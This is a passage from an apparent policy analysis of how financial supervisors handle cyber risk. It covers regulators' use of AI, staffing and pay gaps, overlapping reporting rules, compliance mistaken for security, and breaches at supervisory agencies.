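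The report also argues that regulators should adopt AI agents to keep up with the firms they oversee. Agents may help regulators handle large volumes of documents, but the survey does not show that authorities with more AI supervise better. The agents would also need access to confidential data, which could create the same weakness that the Binance attackers exploited.

### Staff, pay and budgets

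Authorities in the Cambridge survey named a lack of training (48%), talent (47%) and technology (45%) among their main obstacles to using AI. At the launch, Harish Natarajan of the World Bank said authorities in emerging economies often lack the data and skills they need.

Richer countries have similar problems. In 2023 Britain's National Audit Office found that a shortage of crypto skills had slowed the FCA's registration of crypto firms. The same year, the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller American banks, found that the agency's programme for examining banks' technology was out of date.

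American authorities have since been shrinking. In April 2025 the FDIC planned to cut about 1,250 jobs, a fifth of its workforce. Later that year the Federal Reserve Board announced that it would cut its supervision division by about 30%, to around 350 posts, by the end of 2026. These figures cover all kinds of staff and exclude examiners at the regional Reserve Banks, so they do not show how many technology specialists left. But smaller agencies will find it harder to add short, technical inspections to check whether banks have made their repairs.

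Supervisors may find it harder to offer competitive pay than to secure funding. The ECB charges banks for supervising them, and the FDIC and the Federal Reserve do not depend on annual budgets from Congress. Britain's AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, while Anthropic has advertised research engineering jobs in the United States at more than $300,000. These are not bank examiners' salaries, but supervisors have to recruit some of the same people. Authorities could share specialists, or borrow them from a body like AISI for a particular inspection.

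### Overlapping requests

Each request from a supervisor may be reasonable, but together they can take security staff away from protecting their systems. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal rules on reporting cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies and covering many industries. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, says security teams at some banks spend up to 70% of their time on compliance and examinations. Its members want fewer rules, and some of that time goes to work the banks should do anyway, such as listing their systems.

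Answering similar questionnaires from several authorities burdens small firms most. Suppose five authorities each send one that takes 120 hours to answer. The 600 hours of work would occupy a security team of 40 for less than two days, but a team of two for seven and a half weeks.

Authorities have responded by delaying or simplifying some requirements. The ECB postponed its annual technology questionnaire, and DORA gives some small firms a simpler set of duties. In 2025 the FSB published a common format for incident reports, and the FSRA revised its own forms to match the FSB's work, according to the FSRA's *Updates to Information Technology (“IT”) and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2026). The European Commission has proposed a single entry point for reports required under several EU laws. A common form saves time only if authorities accept one another's copies and do not add their own questions.

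### Mistaking compliance for safety

A firm can meet a requirement without being well protected. The American retailer Target passed an audit against the card industry's security standard in September 2013. Within about three months, attackers had stolen the details of 40 million payment cards from the company.

Supervisors can make this mistake too if their questions are too simple. In the third quarter of 2025, before it authorised Binance's global platform, the FSRA surveyed 315 firms and received 263 replies. The FSRA's *Cyber Risk Survey Findings and Recommendations* (2026) shows that most questions allowed only a yes or no answer. A firm that fixes serious flaws in a day and one that takes six months could both truthfully say they have a process for managing vulnerabilities. The FSRA did ask firms whether they rehearsed their incident plans and which kinds of simulated attack they used.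 It found limited use of penetration tests and told larger firms to do more.

There is much less evidence that rules make managers careless. In the ECB's 2024 stress test, closely questioned banks increased their security spending, which suggests the opposite. The danger of carelessness is probably greatest when a firm submits documents and hears nothing back.

### Supervisors as targets

Supervisors also collect information that attackers want. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, told Congress that attackers had read emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. They reportedly had access to about 100 officials' accounts for more than a year. In late 2020, attackers stole files from New Zealand's central bank through a supplier's file-transfer service.

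Both cases show that the danger is real, although neither shows that attackers used the stolen information to break into a bank. The action plans that the ECB has collected would be more useful to attackers trying to do so.

The American breach also made supervision harder. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly stopped sending some information to the regulator electronically because they feared for their security. Supervisors could reduce the risk to banks by leaving the most sensitive details at the bank, where inspectors can read them on site, and keeping only what they need to compare banks. This would make it harder to search for shared weaknesses during an attack, so supervisors would still need a central list of the software and suppliers each bank uses.
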